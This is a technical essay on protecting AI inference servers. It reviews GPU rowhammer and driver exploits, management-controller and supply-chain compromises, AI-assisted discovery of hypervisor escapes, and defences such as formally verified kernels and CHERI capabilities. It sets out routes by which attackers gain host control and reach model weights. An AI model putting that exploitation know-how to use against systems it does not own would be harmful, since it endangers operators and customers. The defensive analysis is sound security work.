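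GPUBreach works even with the IOMMU on. The IOMMU blocks the GPU from most of main memory, but it has to leave open the buffers through which the GPU and its driver exchange messages. Normally only privileged parts of the GPU write to those buffers, and the driver used the lengths and positions it found there without checking them. Lin and colleagues counted dozens of these unchecked uses in the driver. The attacker altered a message to make the driver write past the end of its own buffer into the kernel's private memory. The attacker could then become root on the host if they could also learn where the kernel had placed certain data.

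The IOMMU cannot verify that the contents of those buffers are safe for the driver to act on, so the driver has to check every value it receives from the GPU, as Lin and colleagues recommend. On the inference server described earlier, the driver runs in the customer's virtual machine, so the same flaw would give an attacker control of the guest kernel and access to the weights and the signing key, but not control of the hypervisor.

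Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores extra bits that let the hardware correct one flipped bit in a group and detect two. Lin and colleagues say their attack does not work with ECC on. They expect a stronger version might, because attacks on ordinary main memory have flipped three or more bits at once without being detected. ECC also takes up about 6% of the card's memory and reduces its speed by up to 10%. Two cloud providers were renting out cards of this type with ECC off by default. BleepingComputer's *New GPUBreach attack enables system takeover via GPU rowhammer* notes that consumer GPUs without ECC have no mitigation.

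In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues tested 25 GPUs from two generations and found that nearly all of the A6000s were vulnerable to bit flips, so the problem is not limited to a single defective card. Their method caused an average of 129 flips per memory bank, while earlier work had found eight flips across four banks.

The evidence is weaker for large AI servers. Most of them use a different type of memory, HBM, and Lin and colleagues knew of no demonstrated Rowhammer attack on GPUs that have it. But the flaws in the driver do not depend on the memory type. The team reproduced the driver part of the attack on a laptop card and an L4 server card by simulating the bit flips. An attacker who gained control of the GPU's page tables through any other fault could reach the kernel by the same route.

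Physical access opens further routes, including attacks on trusted execution environments, which the discussion of confidential computing covers.

### Flaws in management controllers

A management controller can be corrupted through its network connection, without access to the server's main processor. In March 2025 AMI, which supplies controller firmware to many server makers, published a security advisory for CVE-2024-54085, a flaw that let an attacker bypass the controller's login over the network. The controller trusts requests from the server it manages, and it accepted outside requests that imitated them.

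The attacker could then do anything an administrator could do on the controller, including replace firmware. Operators usually keep controllers on a separate network, where an intruder can't reach them without already controlling another machine on that network. In June 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, so this corruption, unlike the KVM escapes and the GPU attacks, has happened outside a laboratory.

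### Updates and the people who release them

An attacker who controls an update can corrupt the core without finding a flaw in it. Operators install new kernels, drivers and firmware because the vendor has signed them, and the new code runs with all the privileges of the code it replaces.

The best-known case is the compromise of SolarWinds' Orion, software that monitors large networks and often holds administrator credentials for them. Intruders got into the company's build system and added a backdoor to Orion before the company signed it. Up to 18,000 customers installed the compromised version in 2020. They took its genuine signature as proof that the file was safe, though it showed only that SolarWinds had released it.

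Someone inside a project can corrupt a privileged component without breaking in. A contributor to XZ Utils, a compression library in most Linux systems, spent about two years gaining the right to publish releases. In 2024 the contributor used the library to add a backdoor to the program that handles remote logins on some of those systems. The library had no special privilege of its own, but its code ran as root when the login program loaded it. An engineer at Microsoft noticed that logins had slowed slightly and traced the cause before most distributions had adopted the release. Part of the malicious code appeared only in the release archives, so reviewing the public source could not have revealed all of it.

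In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a defective update to a product with a component in the Windows kernel, and Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed. The defect was a mistake, but a malicious update sent through the same channel could have read those machines' memory.

Unmitigated Risk also proposes that vendors publish each build in an append-only log like the one described earlier. Apple does this for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle some AI requests from its devices. A device sends data only to a server whose measured software matches a published build. A vendor that wanted to send one victim a special version would have to publish that version where everyone could see it. Logging a build does not show whether it is harmful, so the log would have recorded the backdoored Orion like any other release, but it would also have given outsiders a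 fixed copy to examine.

Updates fix flaws in kernels and drivers, but attackers can also use them to insert malicious code. An operator who waits a month before installing a new kernel gives others time to notice a malicious release, but leaves known vulnerabilities unpatched for that month.

### How quickly AI systems find flaws in privileged code

PwnEscape is the clearest 2026 case of an AI system helping to find a flaw in a privileged core. Clubic reports that pwn.ai's researchers found the flaw in three days with an automated system built mainly on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and that people steered the search and checked the results. Using the model cost less than $700. Gerke traces the flaw to a 2008 version of Linux, so it had been in widely read code for about 18 years.

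Rediscovering the flaw took less time than finding it did. Cybernews' *“New class” of Linux kernel flaws puts cloud at risk* reports that Adel Ka, a security lead at Perplexity AI, did so with an AI assistant in under two hours. Ka had seen an image of the bounty notice and gave the assistant a one-word hint, the name of the interface between guests and the host's devices. Yibelo replied that the search became much easier once developers had begun discussing the flaw on public mailing lists.

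These figures describe one success. The $700 excludes the researchers' time, and a rate of discovery would have to count the searches that found nothing. AWS (2026) thanks Anthropic for reporting a flaw in Firecracker but does not say whether an AI system found it. In SC Media's *Linux bug dormant for 16 years can cause a VM escape*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs predicts that more flaws 10 to 15 years old will be found over the next 12 to 18 months, as automated tools reach code that people stopped reading. PwnEscape fits this prediction, but it is a single case.

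Dai Zovi claims that excess code becomes a greater liability as AI makes flaws easier to find. The usual reply is that defenders have the same tools. Defenders can also search code before they release it, and one fix protects everyone who installs it. The record so far gives this reply some support, since researchers reported Januscape, PwnEscape and the Firecracker flaw to people who could fix them. But the record is biased, because attackers who find an escape have good reason to keep it secret.

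A small calculation helps to separate what is right in each position. Suppose that a flaw is present in a piece of code, that attackers find it at a rate *a* per year and defenders at a rate *d*, and that a flaw is harmless once defenders have found it. The chance that attackers find it first, within *t* years, is

*a*/(*a* + *d*) × (1 − e^(−(*a* + *d*)*t*))

Take illustrative rates of 2% a year for attackers and 8% for defenders, and then let AI speed up the search.

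| Search speed | Attackers first, within one year | Attackers first, eventually |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.9% | 20% |
| Both sides 10 times faster | 12.6% | 20% |
| Both sides 100 times faster | 20% | 20% |
| Attackers only, 10 times faster | 17.4% | 71% |
| Attackers only, 100 times faster | 84% | 96% |

If attackers and defenders speed up equally, defenders still find four out of five flaws, so the eventual risk from each existing flaw does not change. But flaws that might have stayed hidden for decades are found within a few years, so when both sides are 10 times faster, an operator's risk in the coming year rises more than sixfold. The liability therefore grows even when defenders keep pace, though by less than Dai Zovi's multiplier.

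The calculation favors defenders by treating a flaw as harmless once they have found it. Linux's network developers accepted the fix for PwnEscape on 8 October, and it entered the main kernel on 14 October. At the end of the month, three weeks after the fix was accepted, SUSE and Ubuntu were still preparing some of their versions of it. Rediscovering the flaw took under two hours. Each host also needs a restart, which interrupts its customers, and nothing a customer installs inside a guest can help. Hetzner, a German hosting company, used a temporary filter while it waited. Gerke says the developer responsible for the fix called it an extra safeguard, with a fuller check still to come. AI speeds up writing fixes, and perhaps testing them, but it does less to speed up the restarts.

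Removing code that nobody needs avoids this race. Krell notes that most deployments use the processor's own second stage of address translation and never run the code at fault in Januscape, but nested virtualization brings that code back into use. A host that does not offer nesting to its guests closes that route from guest to host. Similarly, the Firecracker flaw that Anthropic reported affected only an optional way of connecting devices, which is off by default.

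PwnEscape was in code that almost every host needs so that guests can send packets, so no operator could have removed it as unnecessary. But the code had more privilege than it needed. It fills in a checksum, yet it ran with the whole kernel's access to memory, so one misplaced write could expose every guest on the machine.

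## Small, formally verified cores

A designer could move code like the checksum routine behind PwnEscape out of the privileged core and give it access only to the packets it handles. If enough code moves out, engineers may be able to prove that what remains in the core is correct. The core can still reach everything on the machine, but it becomes much harder to corrupt.

### Moving code out of the kernel

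The computer scientist John Rushby coined the term "separation kernel" in 1981 for a minimal component that divides a machine into isolated compartments. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* describes his idea as separating policy from mechanism. The kernel only enforces the boundaries between compartments, while other software decides how much memory each compartment gets and which one runs next. Making those decisions takes a lot of code, and a mistake in that code may waste memory or starve a program of processor time but should not break a boundary.

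A microkernel applies a similar idea to a general-purpose operating system. Linux is a monolithic kernel, which means its file systems, network code and most device drivers run in kernel mode. In a microkernel system, they run in user mode as separate programs called servers, each with its own address space. To read a file, an application sends a message to the file server, and the microkernel carries the message and the reply. A driver gets access to its own device's registers and little else. An attacker who corrupts the network server can drop packets but cannot read the file server's memory.

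Biggs, Lee and Heiser (2018), in *The Jury Is In*, put Linux at about 26 million lines of code and the microkernel seL4 at about 9,000. At one bug per 2,000 lines, the most optimistic density they found in the literature, Linux would contain about 13,000 bugs and seL4 four or five. No single machine runs all of Linux's code, so 13,000 overstates the number of bugs one server is exposed to.

Even four or five bugs are too many if one of them lets an attacker take over the core. In *seL4*, Heiser (2026) cites critical vulnerabilities in QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx, three commercial systems built on microkernels. A small core has fewer flaws for an attacker to find, and its size also makes it practical to prove that it has none.

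Microkernel systems are somewhat slower than monolithic ones. In a monolithic system, a service request takes two switches between user and kernel mode. In a microkernel system, the same request takes four switches and two changes of address space. Microkernels of the 1980s were slow enough to hurt the idea's reputation. In the 1990s the L4 microkernel, from which seL4 descends, showed that message passing could be fast, and a round trip now typically takes 500 to 800 processor cycles. Heiser (2025), in *Why change the kernel ...?*, estimated the overhead for a busy system making 61,000 service requests a second. With two round trips per request at 1,000 cycles each, it is 122 million cycles a second, or about 4% of one 3 GHz core. Heiser is one of seL4's designers, and the estimate uses assumed figures, but they are easy to check.

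### What seL4's developers proved

A formal proof covers every input and every state that its mathematical model allows, while a test covers only the inputs it runs. The seL4 kernel's developers wrote a specification of what each kernel operation should do, and in 2009 they finished proving that the C code does exactly that. They used Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks each logical step of a proof. This proof of functional correctness rules out buffer overflows and similar programming errors, because code that overflows a buffer does not do what the specification describes.

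A correct implementation of a bad specification could still leak secrets, so the developers went on to prove security properties of the specification itself. *Formalization of security* (2026), a survey, lists three:

- Integrity means that a component cannot change anything it has no authority to write.
- Authority confinement means that a component cannot acquire authority beyond what the system's policy allows.
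- Intransitive noninterference means that information travels between components only along permitted channels. If a program may send data to a filter, and the filter may send data to the network, the program's data can reach the network only through the filter.

Authority confinement is meant to stop components from granting themselves access. In seL4, a component outside the kernel can change page tables only by presenting a capability, an unforgeable token that identifies an object and the ways its holder may use it. seL4's developers acknowledge that its security properties hold only if the builder configures the system correctly. If a builder gives a driver access to the memory that holds a model's weights, for example, the kernel will let the driver read them. The kernel also does not limit how far an attack spreads within a component. CHERI-seL4 addresses this with capabilities built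 into the processor.

The first seL4 proof ran to about a quarter of a million lines, nearly 30 for each line of kernel code, according to NWQuantum's *Isabelle/HOL*, a repost of an Amazon article. microkerneldude's *microkernels really do improve security* (2018), a post on Heiser's blog, puts the original effort at about 12 person-years, and the total cost at two to three times that of building a similar system with conventional quality assurance. The post also claims that verification effort grows with the square of code size. Linux is nearly 3,000 times as large as seL4, so by that rule a proof of Linux would take about 100 million person-years. An extrapolation that large isn't reliable, but the rule explains why verification has depended on making the core small first.

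A proof also must be updated as the code changes, because it applies to only one version. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) reported keeping seL4's proof current through almost a decade of changes. AI systems may now reduce the labour. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes using AI agents to verify xv6, a small teaching kernel. If proofs come to need much less labour, designers could verify larger cores, or some of the drivers they have moved outside the core.

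### What the proofs assume

Each proof is about a mathematical model, and someone has to check by other means that the real machine matches it. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the main assumptions behind the kernel's proofs.

| Assumption | What could go wrong if it fails |
|---|---|
| About 340 lines of assembly code are correct | The kernel mishandles entry, exit or direct access to hardware |
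| About 1,200 lines of boot code leave the kernel in the right starting state | The kernel starts from a state that the proof never considered |
| The hardware works as modelled, and nobody has tampered with it | The processor or memory changes data that the code handled correctly |
| Code that manages the processor's caches, including cached translations, is correct | A program keeps access to a page that the kernel has taken back |
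| Devices that use DMA are absent or well behaved | A device overwrites the kernel |
| The model includes every channel that carries information (confidentiality proof only) | A program learns secrets from timing |

The hardware assumption excludes memory faults such as Rowhammer. seL4's developers say the assumption is false for timing. Their model covers where the kernel stores information but not how long operations take.

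The DMA assumption is especially hard to meet on an AI server because GPUs and fast network cards depend on DMA. Under seL4's assumptions, each of these devices needs a verified driver, and GPU drivers are currently far too large to verify. An IOMMU could restrict the devices instead, but one version of seL4's list of verified configurations excludes it on both 64-bit Arm and x86 processors, and on x86 also excludes hardware support for virtual machines. A builder who turns on the IOMMU gets a safer machine, but the proof no longer covers its configuration.

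NOVA, another small core that serves as both microkernel and hypervisor, does use the IOMMU. Help Net Security's *NOVA microhypervisor brings AMD DMA isolation to shared AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that NOVA's latest release restricts devices' memory access page by page on AMD machines by default. The developers keep NOVA's specification and proofs on a separate branch from the released code, and the project is still experimental.

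seL4's proofs have a better record against compiler errors. On 32-bit Arm and on RISC-V, an open processor architecture, automatic tools can verify that the compiled program matches the C code, so an error in the compiler would show up. NWQuantum reports that seL4's developers have observed no bugs in the verified parts of the code. An attacker would therefore do better to look at the assembly, the boot code and the devices.

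### How many Linux flaws a microkernel would have stopped

Biggs and colleagues tried to measure how much this design would help. They took all 115 Linux vulnerabilities rated critical (9.0 or more out of 10) as of late 2017 and assessed what effect each would have had in a hypothetical operating system built on seL4 with all of Linux's functions.

They judged how much damage each flaw could do to an imaginary bug-free application that needed network access, file storage and a display. They assumed the worst about each flaw, so if a report said an attacker might run code, they assumed the attacker could. Two of them rated every flaw separately, and the third settled disagreements. They excluded three reports that lacked enough detail to judge, which left 112.

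| Effect of the microkernel design | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminates the flaw, even without a proof | 33 | 29% |
| Eliminates the flaw if the kernel is verified | 12 | 11% |
| Limits the attacker to halting one service | 19 | 17% |
| Limits the attacker to one service, but data could still leak or change | 43 | 38% |
| Makes no difference | 5 | 4% |

One of the 33 flaws was in a driver for wireless USB devices. A crafted packet could make the driver copy too much data and overwrite kernel memory. If the driver had run as a separate server, it could have damaged only its own memory, which the application did not depend on. The 12 flaws that needed a proof to rule out were in code for tasks that any kernel has to do. For example, the kernel on some phones mishandled memory pages marked as executable but not readable, which could let a program gain the kernel's privileges.

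The same reasoning applies to the 2026 escapes. The flaw behind PwnEscape was in network code, which a designer can move out of the core. Januscape came from an error in managing page tables, which a core that isolates virtual machines has to manage itself. A proof covering the page-table code could have stopped Januscape, but separation alone would not have.

Biggs and colleagues conclude that 96% of the flaws would no longer have been critical, but that figure includes the 43 cases in which data could still leak or change. Those cases matter a great deal for an AI inference server. If its operator moved the GPU driver out of the kernel, an attacker who corrupted the driver would lose access to the signing key and the audit log, but could still steal the weights because the driver would still control the GPU's memory.

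In one of the five cases where the design made no difference, the flaw was in a touchscreen driver. The driver needed access to a bus inside the phone, and an attacker could use that bus to replace the phone's unsigned firmware. The attacker's code would then run before the kernel started, so a proof about the kernel would no longer apply. Management controllers that can rewrite host firmware create the same problem on servers.

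The study is limited because its operating system was hypothetical and its ratings depend on an application written to distrust every service it uses. In the text, Biggs and colleagues rate one file-system flaw as a loss of availability only, because the application could encrypt its files, but their full table also lists a loss of confidentiality and integrity. Correcting this entry would barely change the totals, but the example shows how much the ratings depend on the application's own protections.

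The sample is also uneven. Of the 115 flaws, 74 have identifiers from 2016 or 2017, and two of the paper's four worked examples concern phones. The authors allow for a statistical uncertainty of about nine percentage points, but this does not cover these biases or one judge's role in designing seL4. The broad result, that most critical flaws were in code that did not need the kernel's privileges, would hold despite considerable disagreement over individual ratings.

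### The Nitro Isolation Engine

AWS announced its own verified core in December 2025. Since 2017 the Nitro Hypervisor had isolated customers' virtual machines on AWS's servers, but it also contained device drivers, business logic and features specific to AWS. AWS has now moved the isolation into a much smaller component, the Nitro Isolation Engine, which is written in Rust and was designed for verification from the start. It became generally available on 10 June 2026 with the first servers to use AWS's Graviton5 processor, a launch Wheatley (2026) reported in *AWS' powerful Graviton5 CPU makes its debut*. Customers using those servers cannot turn the engine off.

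The engine runs beneath the rest of the hypervisor. According to Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, it controls all access to a virtual machine's memory, saved processor registers and devices. The rest of the hypervisor still creates virtual machines, schedules them and moves them between servers, but AWS has reduced its privileges, so it must use the engine for any operation that touches a virtual machine's state.

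Li, Li and colleagues (2021) had already divided KVM into a small core and a set of untrusted services in *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor*. They proved security properties of the whole hypervisor by verifying only the core. AWS's contribution was to deploy such a design in a commercial cloud.

The published architecture shows roughly what happens when a virtual machine, A, needs another page of memory:

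1. The hypervisor picks a free physical page, *p*, and decides where it should appear in A's address space.
2. The hypervisor cannot write A's second-stage page table, so it sends the engine a request that names A, *p* and the chosen address.
3. The engine checks the request. To preserve isolation, it has to refuse if *p* already belongs to another virtual machine or to the engine itself.
4. The engine adds *p* to A's table. A can now store data there, and the hypervisor cannot read it.
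5. When A shuts down, the hypervisor asks for the page back. The engine removes *p* from A's table and erases its contents before anyone else can use it.

A corrupted hypervisor can still disrupt the service by denying A memory or never running it. If the hypervisor tried to assign *p* to an attacker's virtual machine while A was using *p*, the engine would block the change. To read A's data, the attacker would also have to find a flaw in the engine.

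### What AWS proved about the engine

Saidi lists four properties that AWS established: functional correctness, memory safety, the absence of errors that would stop the program, and the confidentiality and integrity of guests' data. AWS's engineers also used Isabelle/HOL. They wrote a contract for each function, stating what must be true before it runs and what will be true afterwards. One contract covers a virtual processor's request to turn itself on. The processor must already be on to make the request, so the engine returns an error code, and the contract guarantees that nothing else in the system changes. The proofs also show that every function finishes.

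A simplified example shows how a finite proof can cover an unlimited sequence of requests. Let *P*(X) be the set of physical pages that X's second-stage table maps. Leaving aside pages shared on purpose, isolation requires that for any two virtual machines A and B,

*P*(A) ∩ *P*(B) = ∅

The condition holds when the server starts, because no virtual machines exist yet. If engineers prove that no request can change it from true to false, then it holds after any number of requests, in any order.

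Separate page tables are not enough for confidentiality, because a secret can leak in other ways. In step 5, for instance, A's data could pass to the next user of *p* if the engine did not erase the page. AWS's engineers ruled out such leaks by proving a form of noninterference. The idea is to compare two imaginary servers that look identical to an observer but differ in a secret. If the observer could ever tell them apart, the secret would have leaked. So the engineers must show that every step preserves the resemblance:

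if *s* ≈ *t*, then step(*s*) ≈ step(*t*)

Here *s* and *t* are the states of the two servers, and ≈ means that the observer cannot distinguish them.

Amazon Science gives the example of a machine with one public and one private register. The public register starts at 0, and a program sets it to 1 only if the private register holds 1. Anyone who can read the public register afterward can tell whether the private register holds 1. The program never copies the private register, but it violates noninterference because two machines that differ only in their private registers can end up with different public ones.

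On a cloud server, A's private memory corresponds to the private register. The proof has to allow exceptions, because a virtual machine that could reveal nothing would be useless. Mulligan (2025) says in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, the announcement to researchers, that the property holds except for permitted flows of information out of a virtual machine. Integrity is simpler and means that an operation on one virtual machine leaves the private state of every other unchanged.

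In December 2025 Mulligan gave the size of the models and proofs as about 260,000 lines. Six months later, with the engine in general use, Amazon Science put it at 330,000, an increase of 27%. These lines include the proofs and descriptions of the processor, the code and the properties. A longer proof may cover more code or describe the same code in more detail, so the growth alone does not show how much safer the engine has become. NWQuantum reports that an ordinary laptop checked an earlier version, of about 250,000 lines, in half an hour.

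### What AWS has not yet proved

The proofs do not yet cover the whole engine. In a 2026 conference abstract, Becker, Chong and colleagues report that AWS has verified the main requests for managing virtual machines, control of their power state, various utility requests, and part of the handling of failed memory accesses and similar faults. They also plan to verify the management of PCI devices and the virtual interrupt controller. Both are in the engine, so until AWS verifies them, a flaw in either could undermine isolation.

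Either gap could matter. The ITScape flaw was in KVM's virtual interrupt controller, so code that does this job has had serious mistakes before. AWS has used separate tools to verify the engine's locks, which guard against timing errors like the one behind ITScape. Parno (2026) says in *Developing provably correct Rust code with Verus* that AWS applied one of these tools, Verus, to key components of the engine.

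PCI is the standard connection between a processor and devices such as GPUs. A hypervisor that gives a virtual machine a GPU has to manage a PCI device, and the code for this is the other part still to be verified. Graviton5 is a general-purpose processor, although AWS markets it for AI agents. InfoQ's *AWS Graviton5 Reaches General Availability with 192 Cores* suggests that the verified boundary is useful to teams that run untrusted agent code, which seems right because such code runs mostly on ordinary processors. The proofs do much less to keep a model's weights secret while they are in a GPU.

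A designer can also reduce what needs verifying by making the core smaller. *Systems, methods, and media for trusted hypervisors*, a patent text, describes a core that manages page tables but leaves interrupts and device traffic to the untrusted part. The smaller core is easier to verify, but the design relies on guests to protect their own traffic by encrypting everything they send.

AWS's proofs also assume that the hardware and the Rust compiler are correct. seL4's developers removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors by checking the compiled program. Outsiders have seen only part of the evidence for the engine. AWS has published the tools it built for the proofs and a white paper on the assumptions. When the engine became generally available, Saidi wrote that AWS planned to let third parties inspect the source code and the proofs. The security company NCC Group reviewed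 the Nitro System in 2023, before AWS announced the engine.

### What a proof does to the risk

The engine is still a single point of failure for the secrecy of every virtual machine on its server, because it writes all their second-stage page tables. The proof makes the engine harder to corrupt but does not reduce its privileges, so if an attacker replaced it with a different program, that program could map any page.

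For example, suppose a core without a proof has a 2% chance of being corrupted in a given year. Flaws in its code account for 1.5%, and malicious updates, insiders and faulty hardware for the other 0.5%. If a proof removes nine tenths of the risk from flaws, the total falls to about 0.65%. Most of the remaining risk comes from causes the proof does not address, and a successful attacker still gets everything the core can access.

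The proof becomes more valuable as attackers get better at searching for flaws, because faster searching cannot find flaws that the proof has ruled out. If AI made attackers ten times faster, the yearly risk would rise to about 14.5% for the core without a proof and to about 2% for the verified core. Attackers would concentrate on the code and hardware that the proof doesn't cover.

AWS writes, signs and installs the engine, so it could update it to a version that nobody has verified. Customers have some protection from AWS's legal promise, in its service terms, to restrict what its operators may do with customers' data (Wilson, 2026, *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*). The proof protects a customer against other customers and against flaws in the rest of the hypervisor, but a customer who does not want to trust AWS itself needs a machine on which the operator's software cannot read the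 customer's memory.

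## Restricting trusted code with capabilities

Besides proving a core correct, designers can reduce its privileges by giving each piece of trusted code access only to the memory and services it needs. Capabilities restrict access at a much finer grain than page tables, and they can do so even inside the TCB.

### Capabilities and the confused deputy

A capability is an unforgeable token that names an object and gives its holder the right to use that object in stated ways. seL4 requires a capability for changing page tables, but capabilities can name any kind of object. One might let a program read a particular file, and another might let it add entries to a log. A program without a capability for an object cannot use that object.

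An access list stores the same kind of right as a capability, but keeps it with the object, in a list of who may use it. In an access matrix, with programs in rows and objects in columns, an access list is one column, and the capabilities that a program holds are one row. Despite this similarity, Mark Miller, Ka-Ping Yee and Jonathan Shapiro argued in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003) that the two lead to different systems. Under access lists, a program asks for a file by name, and the system grants the request if any of the program's rights allow it. These rights are ambient authority, because the program holds them whatever it is doing and never chooses which one to use. Under capabilities, the program has to present the token for one specific object.

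Norm Hardy showed why the difference matters in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). The operators of a commercial time-sharing system let a compiler write to its own directory so that it could record usage statistics in a file there. The directory also held the system's billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the records. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, and the system checked only the compiler's rights. A confused deputy is a component with broad rights that is induced to use them for a party that lacks them.

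Narrower rights would have helped only partly. If the statistics file were the only file in the directory that the compiler could write to, a user could still name that file and ruin the statistics. The compiler could instead check whether each user may write to the file they name, but then it would have to reproduce the system's rules and apply them correctly every time.

With capabilities, the same job works as follows:

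1. The operators give the compiler a capability to write to the statistics file.
2. The user opens an output file with the user's own rights and passes the resulting capability to the compiler.
3. The compiler writes debugging output using the user's capability, and statistics using its own.

The user has no capability for the billing file, so cannot pass one to the compiler. The compiler needs no check, because each write uses the capability granted for that purpose. The protection disappears if the compiler goes back to accepting file names and opening the files itself.

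A model server can fail in the same way as Hardy's compiler. If it can read every stored conversation and looks them up by number, a user who sends the number of someone else's conversation may get that conversation.

In another 2003 paper, Miller and Shapiro distinguished permission from authority. A component's permissions are the accesses it can make directly. Its authority also includes what it can cause through other components, which is close to what engineers mean by reach. Hardy's user had no permission to write to the billing file but had the authority to overwrite it through the compiler, so an audit of permissions alone would have missed the problem.

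### How CHERI puts capabilities in the processor

The seL4 kernel keeps capabilities in its own memory, and programs use them through system calls. This is practical for pages and message channels, but a system call for every variable would be far too slow. CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions) instead builds capabilities into the processor and uses them to replace pointers, the values programs use to refer to places in memory. An ordinary pointer is a number, so an attacker who can change it can try any address in the program's memory.

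Cheng, Markettos and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive CHERI Compartmentalization for Heterogeneous Accelerators*, describe the format on a 64-bit processor. A capability takes up 128 bits, twice as many as an ordinary pointer, plus one more bit that programs cannot address. Its main parts are:

- the address it currently points to
- bounds, which give the start and end of the memory it may access
- permissions, such as reading, writing or executing
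- a validity tag, the extra bit, which shows that the capability is genuine

The processor checks all of these on every access and stops the program if any check fails. Software can make a new capability only by deriving it from an existing one with special instructions. If *c*′ derives from *c*, the processor ensures that

bounds(*c*′) ⊆ bounds(*c*) and permissions(*c*′) ⊆ permissions(*c*)

The processor can use a capability only if its tag is set, and ordinary writes to memory clear the tag. A program therefore can't forge a capability with wider bounds by writing its 128 bits to memory. Code can reach only the memory that its starting capabilities lead to, plus any that other code gives it access to.

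Suppose a model server stores a 600-byte prompt at address 10,000, next to another user's prompt, and calls a library to split the text into tokens. The server derives a read-only capability for addresses 10,000 to 10,599 and passes it to the library. If an attacker has corrupted the library, the library can still read this prompt, but an attempt to read address 10,600 stops the program, and page tables could not enforce this limit inside one process.

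Code that shares an address space also needs a safe way to call other code. CHERI can seal a capability so that its holder can store it or pass it on but cannot use or change it until something with the right key unseals it. One kind of sealed capability is unsealed only when the processor jumps to it, so the holder can call a function at its proper starting point without getting access to the function's data. An operating system can use these tools to divide a program into compartments, each with its own code and data. CheriBSD's *Userlevel software compartmentalization (experimental)* describes two versions in a FreeBSD system adapted for CHERI. One isolates the libraries inside a program, and the other runs several processes in one address space to reduce the overhead of switching between them.

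CHERI would probably have stopped the PwnEscape leak if the host kernel had set each capability's bounds to a single packet. The misplaced checksum landed inside the packet, so the processor would have allowed that write. But reading the 32 bytes beyond the packet would have exceeded the capability's bounds.

### Limits inside CHERIoT's TCB

CHERIoT adapts CHERI to small, cheap devices that have no page tables. In *CHERIoT RTOS*, Amar, Chen and colleagues (2025) present an operating system for it whose TCB has four components, each trusted for a particular property. They designed the system so that no component can access all memory once the device has started.

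| Component | Size | What it can access | What it is trusted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loader | 1,900 lines of C++ | All memory, during startup only | Every property |
| Switcher | 355 assembly instructions | Every thread's registers and stack, and the tables of compartment entry points | Isolation |
| Memory allocator | 3,100 lines | The whole shared heap, including freed memory | Memory safety of the heap |
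| Scheduler | 1,600 lines | Its own data, and sealed references to threads | Availability |

The loader starts with capabilities for the whole machine. It reads the firmware image, gives each compartment the capabilities that the image specifies, and hands over control. A short routine then erases the loader, and the loader's memory becomes part of the heap, the memory available for programs to allocate while they run.

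The switcher moves threads between compartments. When compartment A calls compartment B, A passes the switcher a capability for one of B's entry points, sealed so that only the switcher can unseal it. The switcher records the return location on a stack that no compartment can access. It clears every register that does not hold an argument, erases the unused part of the thread's stack, gives that part to B, and jumps into B. When B finishes, the switcher erases what B left behind and restores A's capabilities. A and B can therefore exchange arguments and results without leaking anything else through registers or the stack.

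The memory allocator can read and change data on the heap and refuse requests for memory. It has no access of its own to the compartments' code, their fixed data or the threads' stacks. The damage a corrupted allocator could do depends on how much the compartments keep on the heap.

The scheduler decides which thread runs next, but it cannot read or change the threads. Unlike the scheduler in *FlexOS*, it has no access to a sleeping thread's saved registers, because the switcher saves them itself and gives the scheduler only a sealed reference. To run a thread, the scheduler returns that thread's reference, which the switcher checks. A corrupted scheduler can stop threads from running, but it cannot read their data. It also cannot make two threads act as if they both hold the same lock, because it can read the lock but not write to it.

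Amar and colleagues claim that corrupting any one of the three components that remain after startup is not enough to take complete control. The claim is convincing for the scheduler but less so for the switcher. They write that the switcher cannot "directly access any other parts of the system's memory" beyond registers and stacks. But the registers contain capabilities for other memory, and each compartment's table of entry points contains capabilities for that compartment's code and data. A corrupted switcher could presumably use those capabilities instead of passing them on, so its authority may extend to most of the device despite its narrow permissions. The main protection is that the switcher is only 355 instructions long, short enough to examine closely.

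The design also prevents a form of Hardy's problem. A network service needs memory to open a connection. If it always used its own allowance, one client could exhaust that allowance by opening many connections. CHERIoT therefore lets the client pass the service a capability to allocate memory from the client's allowance. The client can mark this capability so that the service cannot keep it after the call, which prevents the service from confusing one client's allowance with another's.

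Engineers can check many of these limits before a device ships. Each compartment has one table of all the capabilities that lead out of it at startup, and the build tools list these tables in a report. An automatic rule can then require, for example, that only one compartment may use the network. Amar and colleagues argue that such a check would have exposed a backdoor like the one in XZ Utils if the backdoor had needed new network access. A compression library in its own compartment also couldn't have altered the login program's memory. The comparison is only approximate, because the original attack relied on loading libraries while a program runs, which CHERIoT does not yet support.

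### Porting, cost and available hardware

Most existing C and C++ programs need few changes to run on CHERI. LWN, a news site for Linux developers, reports that the KDE desktop needed changes to 0.02% of its code. Kernels, memory allocators and programs that generate code as they run are harder to adapt, because they manipulate pointers in unusual ways. According to the FreeBSD Foundation, adapting FreeBSD took far less effort than later work on Linux.

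Dividing a program into compartments takes more work than recompiling it. CHERIoT runs an existing network stack of about 25,000 lines without changes to its code, but Amar and colleagues wrote another 1,700 lines to isolate it and check what passes in and out. An encryption library of about 30,000 lines needed 624 additional lines. Amar and colleagues consider the network stack close to the worst case.

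The processor also does more work. On a standard benchmark, CHERIoT's main test processor was about 21% slower than the same design without CHERI. The designers had made it as small as possible and attribute about eight percentage points of the slowdown to its narrow connection to memory, which a larger chip would not need. In *Deprivileging Low-Level GPU Drivers Efficiently with User-Space Processes and CHERI Compartments*, Metzger, Markettos and colleagues cite an expected overhead of 2–3% for a production processor. Measurements on research processors vary much more. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, adding CHERI made one program 32% slower and another 24% faster.

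Calls between compartments also add overhead. On CHERIoT, an ordinary function call takes 6 processor cycles and an empty call to another compartment takes 209. If the call uses 256 bytes of stack, it takes 452, because the switcher has to erase that memory. A microkernel's message round trip takes 500 to 800 cycles, but on very different processors, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

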